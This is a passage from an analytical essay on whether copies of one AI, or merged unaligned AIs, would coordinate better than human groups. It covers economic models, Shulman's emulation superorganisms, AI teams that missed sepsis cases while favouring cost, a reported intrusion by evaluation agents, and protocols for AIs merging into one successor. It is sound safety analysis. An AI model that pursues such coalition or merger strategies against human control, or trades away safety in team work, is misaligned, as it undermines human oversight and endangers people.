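Suppose a project costs 1 per person, and each person is equally likely to value it at 3 or at nothing. In a large group the average value is close to 1.5, so the project is almost certainly worthwhile. People who value it at nothing will refuse to pay, so the others must pay about 2 each. But each of them can also claim to value it at nothing, and one such claim barely affects whether the project goes ahead. Almost everyone therefore has a reason to make the claim, and the group cannot raise the money. Copies of an AI that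 share a goal would report their true estimates and approve the project.

Compulsion can avoid this problem. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had earlier found procedures that reach efficient outcomes without a subsidy if people must take part even when they expect to lose. Governments use this kind of compulsion when they tax people for projects that some of them do not want.

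Humans who only need to exchange goods lose little by disagreeing, and they lose less as their number grows. But in Taylor's strategy-stealing proof, each human group has to carry out a joint policy, which is more like a joint project than a market. A group that requires every member's consent would do worst when it is large, which is also when the returns to acting together are highest.

### Successive monopolies

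Dai also mentions the gains from merging monopolies in different industries. Suppose a manufacturer is the only supplier of a product, a retailer is its only seller, and neither has any other costs. At a retail price of P, customers buy a quantity Q = 1 − P. A merged firm would charge 1/2, sell 1/2 and earn a profit of 1/4.

Two separate firms each add their own markup. The manufacturer does best by charging the retailer 1/2, and the retailer then charges customers 3/4. They sell only 1/4, and the manufacturer earns 1/8 and the retailer 1/16, for a total of 3/16. Each firm ignores the sales the other loses because of its markup, so together they earn a quarter less than they could, and customers pay more. If copies with a common goal ran the two firms, the manufacturer would supply the product at cost and the pair would earn the full 1/4.

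A contract can achieve the same result without a shared goal. The manufacturer sells at cost and charges the retailer a fixed fee of slightly less than 1/4. The retailer then earns the most by setting the price at 1/2, since it keeps whatever it earns beyond the fee. This works well if the manufacturer knows how much customers will buy. If only the retailer knows, it can understate demand to get a lower fee, and the two are again bargaining over hidden valuations.

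Longer chains do much worse, because each firm adds its own markup on top of the previous firm's. The next table compares this loss with two of the others, using the same examples as above. It shows the share of the best possible joint gain that self-interested parties achieve. The trading figures come from Gresik and Satterthwaite.

| Setting | 2 parties | 4 parties | 12 parties |
|---|---|---|---|
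| Partners who split output equally | 75% | 44% | 16% |
| Monopolies in a chain, each adding a markup | 75% | 23% | 0.1% |
| Buyers and sellers in one market, best procedure | 84% | 94% | 99% |

Two parties lose 25% or less in all of these settings, so a small group with conflicting interests can do nearly as well as a united one. With twelve parties, the loss ranges from almost none to almost total. The severe losses come from simple arrangements that people would normally replace, since partners can bring in an owner and firms can agree on fixed fees. Dai's claim that losses rise faster than the number of parties is therefore plausible for joint production and joint decisions when contracts are poor, but it does not hold for groups in general.

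### Loyal parts and superorganisms

Others had noticed before Dai that an AI might escape such costs. Bostrom's remark about disgruntled employees, which a reader quoted under *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, is from *Superintelligence* (2014). In the same passage, Bostrom observed that bureaucracy and conflicts of interest offset economies of scale in human organisations, but that the parts of an AI system need not have different preferences from the whole. Bostrom added that "perfectly loyal parts" would make it easier to pursue secret goals over a long period. Human conspirators have to worry about informers, so loyalty may help most in activities that depend on secrecy.

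Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, worked out a more detailed case. An emulation is software that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Shulman called a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if its members are willing to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. Its operators would test an emulation's loyalties thoroughly, save it and run copies from the saved version. The copies would agree to be deleted after a limited time, before experience could change their values.

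Shulman expected large gains in productivity. Operators could save an emulation when it was rested and focused, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. This might multiply output severalfold, but Shulman described it as a one-time gain. A superorganism could also keep improving its workers by trying different training methods on thousands of copies, basing the next generation on the most successful ones, and deleting the rest. Only a cumulative advantage like this would let a coalition with 1% of the world's resources keep gaining on everyone else.

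In Shulman's starkest example, a surprise attack would destroy a rival, but the rival's retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. People who care about their own survival would see this as a disaster, but a superorganism could treat the loss as ordinary deletion and use the captured resources to replace its members. This advantage comes from the members' indifference to their own survival. Agreement about goals is not enough, because copies that all want the same future may also want to live through it.

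In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubted that shared values would improve coordination much. Property rights, contracts and trade already achieve most of the gains that Shulman described. For example, an emulation could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its computing power. Once a legal system exists to protect emulations from strangers, applying the same rules among copies takes little extra effort.

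Hanson also thought maintaining shared values would have serious drawbacks. Copies that adapt to different jobs may be impossible to merge again, so a group that keeps returning to a single saved version loses much of what its members learn. Evolution and human institutions have produced strong loyalty in small units, such as a single body or a work team, but much less in species or nations. Hanson took this as a sign that the drawbacks of sharing values increase with the size of the group, and expected superorganisms to be somewhat larger than today's organisations but far smaller than a civilisation.

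The historical pattern is weaker evidence about software than about people, because the nations that failed to unify their citizens' values could not create a million citizens from one tested original. Hanson's point about specialisation is harder to dismiss, but Dai thought specialisation would limit emulations more than AGI. A superorganism that used the best emulation for every task would need emulations of different people, who have different values. Copies of one AGI could perhaps specialise and still keep their original goal, though whether they would is a separate question from how much they would benefit from doing so.

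### Firms run by AI

Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, applied similar reasoning to companies in which AIs do all the work. Patel imagined replacing Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive. These copies could review every piece of code and handle every negotiation according to one plan. A central copy would keep sending out specialised versions of itself and absorbing what they learned. Patel expected such firms to be much larger than today's because coordination inside them would be so easy. However, Patel was only 25% confident that the essay roughly describes how they will work.

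Even so, Patel did not think a single firm would inevitably take over the economy. A firm's internal plans can drift away from what customers want, and profits and losses provide a slow but unbiased check on them. This drift could happen even with a perfectly loyal workforce, since every copy could sincerely pursue the same mistaken plan. In the comments on economies of scale, Dai noted that many intellectuals had once expected on theoretical grounds that Soviet planning would outperform markets. Dai called this a cautionary tale about using theory to predict the future, including Dai's own use of it.

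Patel also predicted a worse conflict between the firm and its shareholders. The AI managers would know nearly everything about the business, while the human owners would know no more than they do now. Automation would end the conflicts among employees but widen the gap in knowledge between the workforce and the owners. This gap would do little harm if the AI is aligned, because it would report honestly to the owners, but an unaligned AI workforce would be united against them.

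In 2025, the AI developer Anthropic tested whether AI could run a business by letting its language model Claude make the key decisions for a small shop, in an early experiment called Project Vend. According to *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025), the model made some very bad choices and the shop failed to make a profit. That result reflects the business sense of one early model. It is no evidence about how much a group gains when its members share a goal, because a shop with one decision-maker has almost no internal conflict to remove.

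### Hayek's objection

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners cannot run an economy well because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. Much of it concerns particular times and places, and people often cannot put it into words. His objection would apply to a very large organisation even if all its members were honest and wanted the same thing. If it still holds, a united AI coalition would also have to leave many decisions to its local members, and unity would help it less than Dai expected.

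Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens Hayek's case by turning local know-how into data that a company can copy and send elsewhere, and by increasing the amount of information a central office can process. Their model has a headquarters and several local managers, such as those running the branches of a café chain. Each manager can make an effort to learn about the neighbourhood, but no contract can specify that effort in advance. Managers who own their cafés try harder, because they keep some of the benefit even if they fall out with headquarters. Headquarters can make each manager's effort more valuable by coordinating the cafés.

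Let λ be the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort. Let α be the fraction of the uncoordinated value that a manager could obtain without headquarters. If the managers' knowledge cannot be transferred, as Hayek believed, the model always favours local ownership. If it can, and headquarters has the capacity to coordinate K of the N cafés, central ownership is sure to be better when

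λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Suppose a chain has 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can coordinate only ten of them, the condition requires λ to be above about 12. If it can coordinate all 100, λ needs to be only about 1.2. Central ownership may also win at lower values, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

The formula separates the effects of conflicting interests from those of limited capacity to process information. The part containing α reflects managers' own interests, since copies that shared the headquarters' goal would make the same effort whoever owned the café. The ratio N/K reflects limited capacity, which affects copies as well. In this example, limited capacity raises the threshold tenfold, while conflicting interests raise it by only about a fifth. Other numbers would give a different balance, but any firm that can buy good AI can improve K, whatever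 its members want.

Some limits on central control will remain for everyone. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that AI systems handle common situations better than rare ones, for which they have little data. Signals also take time to travel, so a controller on Earth cannot steer a Mars rover in real time. The law may require people to make certain decisions locally, even where central control would be more efficient.

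Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of centralisation in American retailing. In the 1980s the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used an expert system at headquarters to tell each shop when to bake, which cookies to promote and when to hand out samples. Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest retailers' market share rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40% today. The share of retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017. Across industries, firms that invest heavily in information technology have grown larger, mainly in sales rather than in staff.

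None of these figures measures the effect of conflicting interests alone. Private equity firms buying up small businesses also contributed to the concentration, and central control may have helped partly by giving store managers fewer chances to act in their own interest. Still, Walmart's employees had ordinary and varied motives, and better information let the company expand far beyond its earlier limits without giving them a common goal. Aligned AI could let human organisations expand further in the same way.

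## Whether copies of one system share goals and work well together

Copies of one AI do not necessarily want the same thing, although the comparisons between people and copies so far have assumed that they do. Copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how it responds to any input. But a company can run one copy to bargain for a buyer and another to bargain for the seller, and the two will work against each other. And two models of completely different design would be on the same side if both wanted only paperclips.

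A common goal does not guarantee effective cooperation either. Two rescuers who both want to find a lost walker can end up searching the same valley. Premise 1 can fail because the same weights may not produce the same goal, and premise 2 can fail because copies with the same goal may not act together effectively.

### Impersonal and self-regarding goals

An impersonal goal names a state of the world, such as a universe with as many paperclips as possible. Copies that share such a goal all aim for the same outcome, regardless of which copy brings it about. A self-regarding goal, such as "reward for me", refers to its holder. Philosophers call words like "me" indexical because what they refer to depends on who uses them. A thousand copies with that goal could all state it in the same words while each aimed for a different outcome.

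Suppose a thousand copies have one chip each, and one copy discovers how to use all the chips twice as productively as the others can. If all the copies want paperclips, the others would hand over their chips at once, but if each copy wants its own reward, they would first ask what they would get in return. They would then face the same problems people do, including shirking and hiding how much they value things.

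Copies that each want reward for themselves are not always rivals. Because a reward signal is only a number, a developer could send the group's full score to all thousand copies, whereas a firm has to divide its output among its partners. Each copy would then gain as much from extra effort as the group did, and the copies' interests would coincide for as long as the arrangement lasted.

Nobody knows whether an unaligned system would have an indexical goal, meaning one that refers to something different for each copy. In training, a model whose goal is a high score for itself behaves the same as one whose goal is to get the task done, as long as doing the task earns the score. Aligned assistants have an indexical goal, since "do what my principal wants" refers to a different principal for each copy.

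In online debates about AI coordination, people have used a human example in place of an AI: billions of uploads (emulations) of the mathematician John von Neumann, all running at once. Some argue that the uploads would act as a bloc, because each would understand how the others think, trust their ability and share their opinions. Others argue that each upload would still be a man who wants a comfortable life, interesting work and credit for it. He would have to compete for these with billions of equally able rivals, and would have little reason to accept deletion so that another von Neumann could prosper.

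Both views could be right about different matters. The uploads might vote together on their legal rights, which would affect them all in the same way, and still compete over pay. The example probably overstates how much AI copies would compete, because evolution gave people a strong concern for themselves and training need not do the same for AIs. The loyalty of Shulman's superorganisms came from testing emulations before copying them, not from copying itself.

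### Rivals who reason alike

Copies with self-regarding goals might still cooperate because they think alike. The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma against one's twin. Two copies in separate rooms each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

In a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one system, each copy scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does. It gets 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But copies that reason identically will make the same choice, so they will either both cooperate and get 3 points each or both defect and get 1. A copy that takes this into account cooperates. Evidential decision theory supports this reasoning, because it recommends the option that a person would be most pleased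 to learn they had chosen, and choosing to cooperate is evidence that the other copy is cooperating too.

Causal decision theorists reject the argument. They hold that people should judge an option by what it causes, and one copy's choice has no effect on the other's. Whether the twin cooperates or defects, a copy gains a point or two by defecting. On this view, pairs of cooperators do well because each was lucky enough to face a cooperator, and each gave up 2 points by cooperating.

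The argument also weakens as copies become less similar. If the other copy matches a player's choice with probability p, an evidential reasoner expects 3p points from cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) from defecting. Cooperating is better only if p is above 5/7, or about 71%. Copies that reason causally, or that match less often, would need repeated dealings or enforceable contracts to cooperate, and people can use these too.

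*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested whether language models treat supposed copies of themselves differently. It used a public goods game that works like a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each of 20 rounds, two models received 10 points each and decided how many to put into a common pool, which was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. If both models put in everything, each got 16 points, and if neither put in anything, each kept 10. If one put in everything and the other nothing, the one that contributed got 8 and the other got 18.

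The first study paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3, for 100 games under each combination of instructions. The experimenters told the models either that they faced "another AI agent" or, falsely, that they faced themselves. When both players were told to put collective welfare first, all four models gave less to a supposed copy, by 0.4 to 2.8 points a round on average. When both were told to maximise their own payoff, all four gave more, by 2.0 to 3.3 points. In a second study, the experimenters reworded the instructions, stopped reminding the models whom they faced and stopped asking for their reasoning. The differences in these two settings shrank to about 0.6 points or less, and some reversed.

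Only the third study used real copies, with four instances of one model in each game. Instances of Sonnet 4 with cooperative instructions contributed up to nearly 2.5 points more in a round when they were told they were playing themselves. Instances of Llama 4 with selfish instructions contributed less when told this. GPT-4o showed no significant difference. Across all models and instructions, 7 of the 12 comparisons were significant.

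A model that followed the twin argument would have given more to its copies regardless of the instructions, but these models did not do so consistently. In the first study, where the experimenters asked for reasons, the models seldom discussed the fact that they were supposedly playing themselves. All four models are much less capable than the best models of late 2026, so their choices are weak evidence about what a more capable system would conclude.

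### Memory, context and further learning

Copies that start with the same goal may not keep it. In the essay *AGIs as collectives*, the researcher Richard Ngo considers groups of AIs that may begin as identical copies but work together as separate individuals, possibly with different goals. A commenter on the essay listed nine degrees of sameness between two instances. The closest pairs are identical bit for bit. In slightly less close pairs, one instance is a later state of the other, the two remember a common past, or they have the same network but no memories in common. In more distant pairs, further training has changed the network, so that one network descends from the other or both descend from a common ancestor. The most distant pairs have separate training or different designs.

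Two conversations with the same assistant are usually in the middle of this range, with the same network but no common memories. They differ in their context, the text that each instance has read and written so far. Context can matter a great deal. In Long and Teplica's games, each instance was instructed in a single sentence to pursue either the group's welfare or its own. If an unaligned system's goals depended as much on its instructions, instances working for different people would have different goals. The argument from unity holds only if training has fixed a goal in the weights firmly enough to survive such differences in context.

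Copies could diverge further if learning changes their weights. An instance that spends a year designing chips would receive different training signals from one that spends the year negotiating contracts, and this might change their goals as well as their knowledge. A coalition of copies could avoid the problem by freezing its weights and passing on lessons as text, but it would probably give up some specialised skill. It could also pool the copies' experience and give them all the same update. This would keep them alike, but a bad update could then change the whole group's goal at once.

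Ngo argues that retraining a group is also difficult because, if the whole group receives one reward for a joint result, it is hard to tell which members earned it. A member that begins to learn a new skill may get in the others' way at first, lower the group's reward and so learn to stop trying. Ngo expects a group to be less goal-directed than a single AI of equal intelligence, because the members' goals may conflict. He adds that competition among the members could still lead the group to behave dangerously.

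Copies would also be hard to unite if capable systems tended to fail without pursuing any stable goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *The Hot Mess of AI* by asking models the same questions many times, usually at least 30. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its error is systematic, or bias. If its answers vary between attempts, part of its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the fraction of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

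Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from scatter. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistently on the hardest questions, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers concluded that when advanced AI fails at long and difficult tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of the wrong goal. If they are right, different copies would often misbehave in different ways.

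RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that the fraction does not measure how large the error is. In the programming tasks, for example, if a model's code passes a test with probability q, the expected squared error is 1 − q and the variance is q(1 − q), so the error-incoherence for that test is q. The code therefore scores 99% for incoherence on a test it passes 99% of the time and zero on a test it always fails. RobertM also pointed out that systematic errors in small models can come from a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal. In reply, one of the paper's authors agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured and that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* adds that the experiments do not settle the paper's conclusion.

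Hägele and colleagues make an exception for badly chosen objectives. They believe the objectives in their own tasks were well chosen, but they worry that if developers train a model on a badly chosen one, systematic error will come to dominate as the model becomes more capable. That error would be in the weights, so every copy would have it.

Copies of one system can cancel out their random mistakes by voting, as long as they can make several attempts before they act. Combining o4-mini's answers in groups of up to 32 reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the size of the group but did not change the bias. Voting therefore does not correct a mistake that all the copies make, although an outsider with a different background might notice it.

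### A common goal with scattered information

In the comments on *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai reported being unable to find a list of the factors that Hanson thought could make even agents with identical values coordinate poorly, either by searching or by asking Hanson directly.

In *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner defined a team as a group whose members all want the same outcome but have different information and control different actions. Nobody in a team has a reason to lie or shirk, but the members still have to choose rules for how each will act on their information and decide which messages are worth sending.

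Suppose two copies of an AI each inspect a different possible site for a power plant. Each site has a one-half chance of being suitable, independently of the other, and each copy sees only its own site. A plant costs 6 to build. One working plant is worth 10 to the group, and a second adds nothing. If one copy can send the other a single yes-or-no message, they can build exactly one plant whenever either site is suitable, for an average gain of 3. Without communication, their best rule is for one copy to build if its site is suitable and the other never to build, for an average gain of 2. They lose a third of the possible gain even though they share the same goal. With ten copies and ten sites, the best rule without communication still gains only 2 on average, while full communication would gain almost 4.

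The two identical copies also need something to distinguish them, because the silent rule gives them different roles. Without it, both will follow the same rule, and the best they can do is for each to build on a suitable site with a probability of 80%, which gains 1.6 on average. A label such as "copy 1" would solve this.

Groups of models can also settle such questions without a leader. In an experiment by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), language-model agents met in random pairs, each picked a name from a list, and both earned a reward if the names matched. Each agent could see only its own recent games, but the whole population came to use the same name. Populations also developed strong preferences for certain names even where individual agents had none, and a committed minority could switch everyone else to a different name. Copies may therefore agree easily on a convention that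 none of them would have chosen alone.

An AI needs almost no effort to send a yes-or-no message. The large company plans that Rohin Shah described in the comments on Dai's post take far more effort to explain. Shah added that different parts of an organisation may also differ in competence. Dai thought that the technical difficulty of moving information between copies would be a much smaller problem than conflicting interests. Dai also suggested that a loyal company could run its divisions almost as separate firms. This would reduce the need for messages.

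Shah saw a drawback in that suggestion. When separate firms compete, their successes and failures show which of them does a job well, whereas the divisions of one company succeed or fail together. Dai answered that each division could keep its own accounts and the company could close any that lost money. Shah agreed but had imagined each division as the only supplier of what it made, so the company would have nothing to compare it with. Shah guessed that the drawback would be small.

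Scattered information and complex plans limit how much a coalition of copies gains from growing. Human groups face the same difficulties and also have conflicts of interest. The copies would therefore keep their advantage over a human group of the same size unless they handled information worse than people do, or were so similar that they missed things a varied group would catch.

### Teams of copies at work

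*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents running on the same model. It built on work by Shen and colleagues, who had found that AI organisations were more effective but less aligned than individual agents. The study used five of Anthropic's Claude models. In its two programming tasks, each team had a project manager and eight coders. The manager divided the job into eight parts, and the coders could not message one another.

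In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal required treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of at least $1,445 across all 100. The agents therefore could not fully meet both goals, and the researchers measured how they made the trade-off over about 30 runs for each model and arrangement.

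The teams caught fewer cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, or 16 to 17 more missed patients out of 28. It was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. The gap did not grow with capability on every task. In the other programming task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Teams of eleven or twelve agents also wrote consulting proposals. Opus 4.1 teams wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, but most of the newer models showed smaller gaps.

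Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, known from psychological studies of bystanders who fail to help in an emergency because others are present. They used another model to read the agents' transcripts and found that teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it harmed patients, and to try to fix the harm once they had noticed it. Across the models, single agents scored on average 24 points higher on safety than teams, but the difference shrank to about 4 points once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

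Neither having the agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document with the safety requirements for the whole system and give one coder the authority to enforce them. In the sepsis task, this raised the teams' average safety score by 32 points, which more than closed the gap with single agents.

These teams show that a group whose members have the same weights and assigned goals may not act as a single member would. But the failure was easy to fix, and a coalition of unaligned copies could just as easily put one member in charge of its common aim. The study also measured which goal the teams sacrificed rather than how much they could achieve. In both programming tasks, a lower safety score usually came with a higher business score.

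Experiments on today's assistants are better evidence about what copies can do than about what unaligned copies would want. An unaligned system built in a similar way could probably divide up work and settle on conventions at least as well, but its motives might be quite different. Developers train assistants to follow instructions closely, and Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that this is partly why team members stayed within their own tasks when they saw harm. Copies that cared about an outcome for its own sake might pursue it even when it fell outside their assigned tasks. But training also makes assistants helpful to others, and copies that each wanted their own reward might cooperate less than the agents in these experiments.

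Real incidents can be just as hard to interpret. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, mention an OpenAI evaluation involving roughly 1,200 agents, about 700 of which took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents might have had a common plan, or each might have responded in the same way to the same situation, and only a common plan would make them a coalition.

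### One lineage, one outcome

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger has argued that the first very powerful AI systems will probably be much alike, because developers will run many copies of a system once they have paid to train it, and other organisations will imitate whatever worked. Nearly all of these systems would then be aligned if the first one was, and unaligned otherwise. Hubinger also expects such systems to cooperate easily.

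This supports premise 1 but creates a problem for the rest of the argument, which depends on a contest between the 1% and the 99%. If all powerful systems are aligned, there is no unaligned minority, and if all are unaligned, humans have no aligned AI with which to copy the unaligned systems' strategies.

Shah disagreed with Hubinger about how similar the systems would be. He expected developers to use the same algorithms but fine-tune their systems (train them further) on different data for different tasks, and he thought alignment would depend heavily on this last stage. Hubinger replied that fine-tuning a sufficiently general system mostly specifies which task it should perform, and does not change whether it is trying to do what people want. Shah also objected that similarity does not ensure cooperation. Humans are very similar to one another and still fight, and even identical systems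 can come into conflict if their goals are indexical (defined relative to the system that holds them).

Hubinger thought the strategy-stealing assumption was still relevant despite his argument, and he reported that Christiano, who also expected systems to be fairly similar in alignment, agreed. Hubinger treated the assumption as a standard for a single system, which should be able to serve human values as well as it could serve any others. Unity still matters on this reading, because copies of a system that all served one impersonal goal could pool everything they had, whereas if they served human values, they would have to serve billions of people separately. This comparison is between two uses of one technology, so it does not require an unaligned rival to exist.

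A contest can occur only if some systems are aligned and others are not. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each train their own system, all equally powerful and each with an independent 10% chance of being unaligned. The chance of a mixed outcome is then about 41%. In most of these cases exactly one system would be unaligned, but it would have a fifth of all AI power, far more than Christiano's 1%. If the developers copied each other's methods, they would tend to succeed or fail together, and mixed outcomes would be less likely.

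Lo and Zhao reach another all-or-nothing result, based on natural selection. They model competition between AI lineages, which are sets of instances that share weights and infrastructure. In their model, an instance is aligned if it helps humans and replicates less as a result, whatever its goals. Occasionally a failure hits every instance in a lineage. Humans then restore some of the instances, favouring those that helped them, and the lineage may also be able to restore itself to some extent.

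When instances act independently, a lineage can hedge by including both self-directed instances, which multiply faster in normal times, and aligned ones, which are more likely to return after a failure. A lineage whose instances all take the same action at any one time cannot hedge this way, so selection favours either full alignment or none. The next table uses Lo and Zhao's formulas to show the aligned share that selection favours when a failure occurs in 5% of generations, helping humans reduces an instance's replication by 10%, and humans restore only aligned instances.

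| Lineage's ability to restore itself, compared with human restoration | Instances act independently | Instances act as one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% |
| 10% | 40.5% | 100% |
| 30% | 21.5% | 0% |
| 60% | 0% | 0% |

In this example, a lineage that acts as one switches from full alignment to none when its ability to restore itself reaches about 16% of what humans provide, while independent instances keep some alignment until about 53%. Acting as one can therefore make a lineage more helpful to humans while it depends on them, but it loses its alignment suddenly when that dependence weakens. Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions because nobody has good estimates of the quantities involved.

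Their model and Hubinger's argument both suggest that copies of one system would tend to end up on the same side. If several lineages existed, the unaligned AIs would then be whole lineages from different developers. Training accidents at separate companies would be unlikely to produce the same goal, so these systems would need something other than a shared goal to unite them.

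## How systems with different goals can merge and act as one

Unaligned systems from different developers could still act as one if they merged, that is, if they replaced themselves with a single agent that pursues a compromise between their goals. Dai expected merging to avoid the bargaining and enforcement that trade requires, as well as the agency costs that follow when companies merge. An AI that wanted only paperclips and one that wanted only staples could then form a coalition as united as a thousand copies of either.

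### Building a joint successor

Before merging, each AI needs to know what the other will do with their combined resources. Asking for the other's source code is not enough, because the other could send a fake. Tim Freeman proposed that an AI could instead prove what program it runs by letting a newly built system replace it, while the other AI watched the construction. Dai later pointed out that the same method could replace both AIs with one:

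1. The AIs agree on a design for their successor.
2. They build it where both can inspect it, and each checks that it runs the agreed program.
3. They hand over their resources, perhaps a little at a time, so that neither has much to gain by stopping early.
4. The original AIs shut down.

Dai thought that checking a new system during its construction would be much easier than proving what program an existing AI is running. The AIs could protect themselves against a partner that withholds its resources. If only one of them hands over its resources, the successor would act exactly as that AI would have acted alone. This safeguard would also help with assets they cannot transfer in small pieces, such as a legal privilege.

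AIs that cannot merge might get the same result if each rewrote itself to pursue a common goal and a trusted third party checked the changes. Dai noticed that this process might stop when only two groups were left, because no third party would remain.

### Why the compromise is a weighted sum

A utility function assigns each outcome a number that shows how much an agent wants it. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about combining several people's utility functions into one. It has two main conditions. First, each person and the joint agent must rank uncertain prospects by expected utility, the average of the possible outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Second, the joint agent must be indifferent between two prospects whenever every person is. As Mongin (1994) states the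 result, the joint utility is then a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + b, where the u's are the individual utilities and the a's and b are fixed numbers. The a's are all positive if the joint agent also prefers any prospect that is better for someone and worse for nobody.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the proof with an example about fruit. Ann would like an apple, Bob would like a strawberry, and both like coconuts least. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether both get the fruit they want or both get coconuts. In another, the coin decides which of them gets the fruit they want, and the other gets a coconut. Each person has a 50% chance of getting the fruit they want in either lottery, so both are indifferent between the lotteries, and the joint agent must be too. Each outcome is equally likely, so if the joint agent gives two coconuts a value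 of 0, the value of satisfying both people must equal the value of satisfying Ann alone plus the value of satisfying Bob alone.

Harsanyi's theorem was about ethics, but a similar result applies to any two parties that build a machine to act for both. A policy for the machine is Pareto-efficient if no other policy is better for one party without being worse for the other. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, plots each policy as a point whose coordinates are the two parties' expected utilities. Because the machine can also choose between policies at random, these points fill a shape with no dents. Every efficient policy lies on the outer edge, where a straight line can touch the shape without cutting into it. The policy therefore maximises a weighted sum of the two expected utilities, with weights given by the slope of that line.

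### A merger in numbers

Suppose a paperclip AI has 80 units of resources and a staple AI has 20. Each can make √n million of its product from n units, because it uses the best materials first. While they remain separate, each spends a tenth of its resources guarding against the other. With the remaining 72 and 18 units, they make about 8.49 million paperclips and 4.24 million staples.

A merged AI would not need the guards, so it could use all 100 units. It would maximise w × paperclips + (1 − w) × staples, with both counted in millions. The AIs choose w, which determines how the merged AI will divide the resources.

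| Weight on paperclips (w) | Units for paperclips | Units for staples | Who gains from merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50 | 50 | Only the staple AI |
| 0.60 | 69 | 31 | Only the staple AI |
| 0.65 | 78 | 22 | Both |
| 0.67 | 80 | 20 | Both |
| 0.70 | 84 | 16 | Only the paperclip AI |

Both AIs gain only if w is between about 0.62 and 0.68. All the policies in the table are efficient, including those that one AI would refuse, and a policy that ignored staples would be efficient too. Efficiency alone therefore does not determine the bargain. Dai came to prefer using cooperative game theory to choose the joint program, because only its solutions ensure that every AI has enough reason to merge.

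The weights also depend on the units of measurement. If the AIs counted paperclips in hundreds of thousands instead of millions, the 80–20 division would need a weight of about 0.17 on paperclips, even though the deal was the same. A weight is therefore a term of the deal and does not measure how much a party matters.

The method needs an addition, such as a lottery, when output rises in proportion to resources. If every unit makes one paperclip or one staple, the merged AI makes only paperclips when w is above one half and only staples when it is below. At exactly one half, every mix is equally good by its goals. Richard Ngo uses a similar example with cakes to argue that weighted sums are a poor basis for merging. The AIs could instead agree on a lottery with an 80% chance of a successor that makes only paperclips. Both would expect more than they would get by staying apart. Ngo objects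 that the loser would have a strong incentive to break the deal. The procedure above avoids this if the successor draws the lottery after the originals have shut down, because the loser could no longer act.

In more realistic cases, some resources would suit one goal better than the other. Suppose there are 100 sites, half of which can make two paperclips or one staple, while the rest can make one paperclip or two staples. If the two AIs each own 25 sites of each kind, each makes 75 of its product. A merged AI that weighted both goals equally would use every site for what it makes best and produce 100 of each. The AIs could also reach this result by trading sites, but merging would save them from negotiating over each one.

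### When the parties disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's result assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Critch showed that fixed weights can be inefficient when people disagree. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90% sure that it will see a green one.

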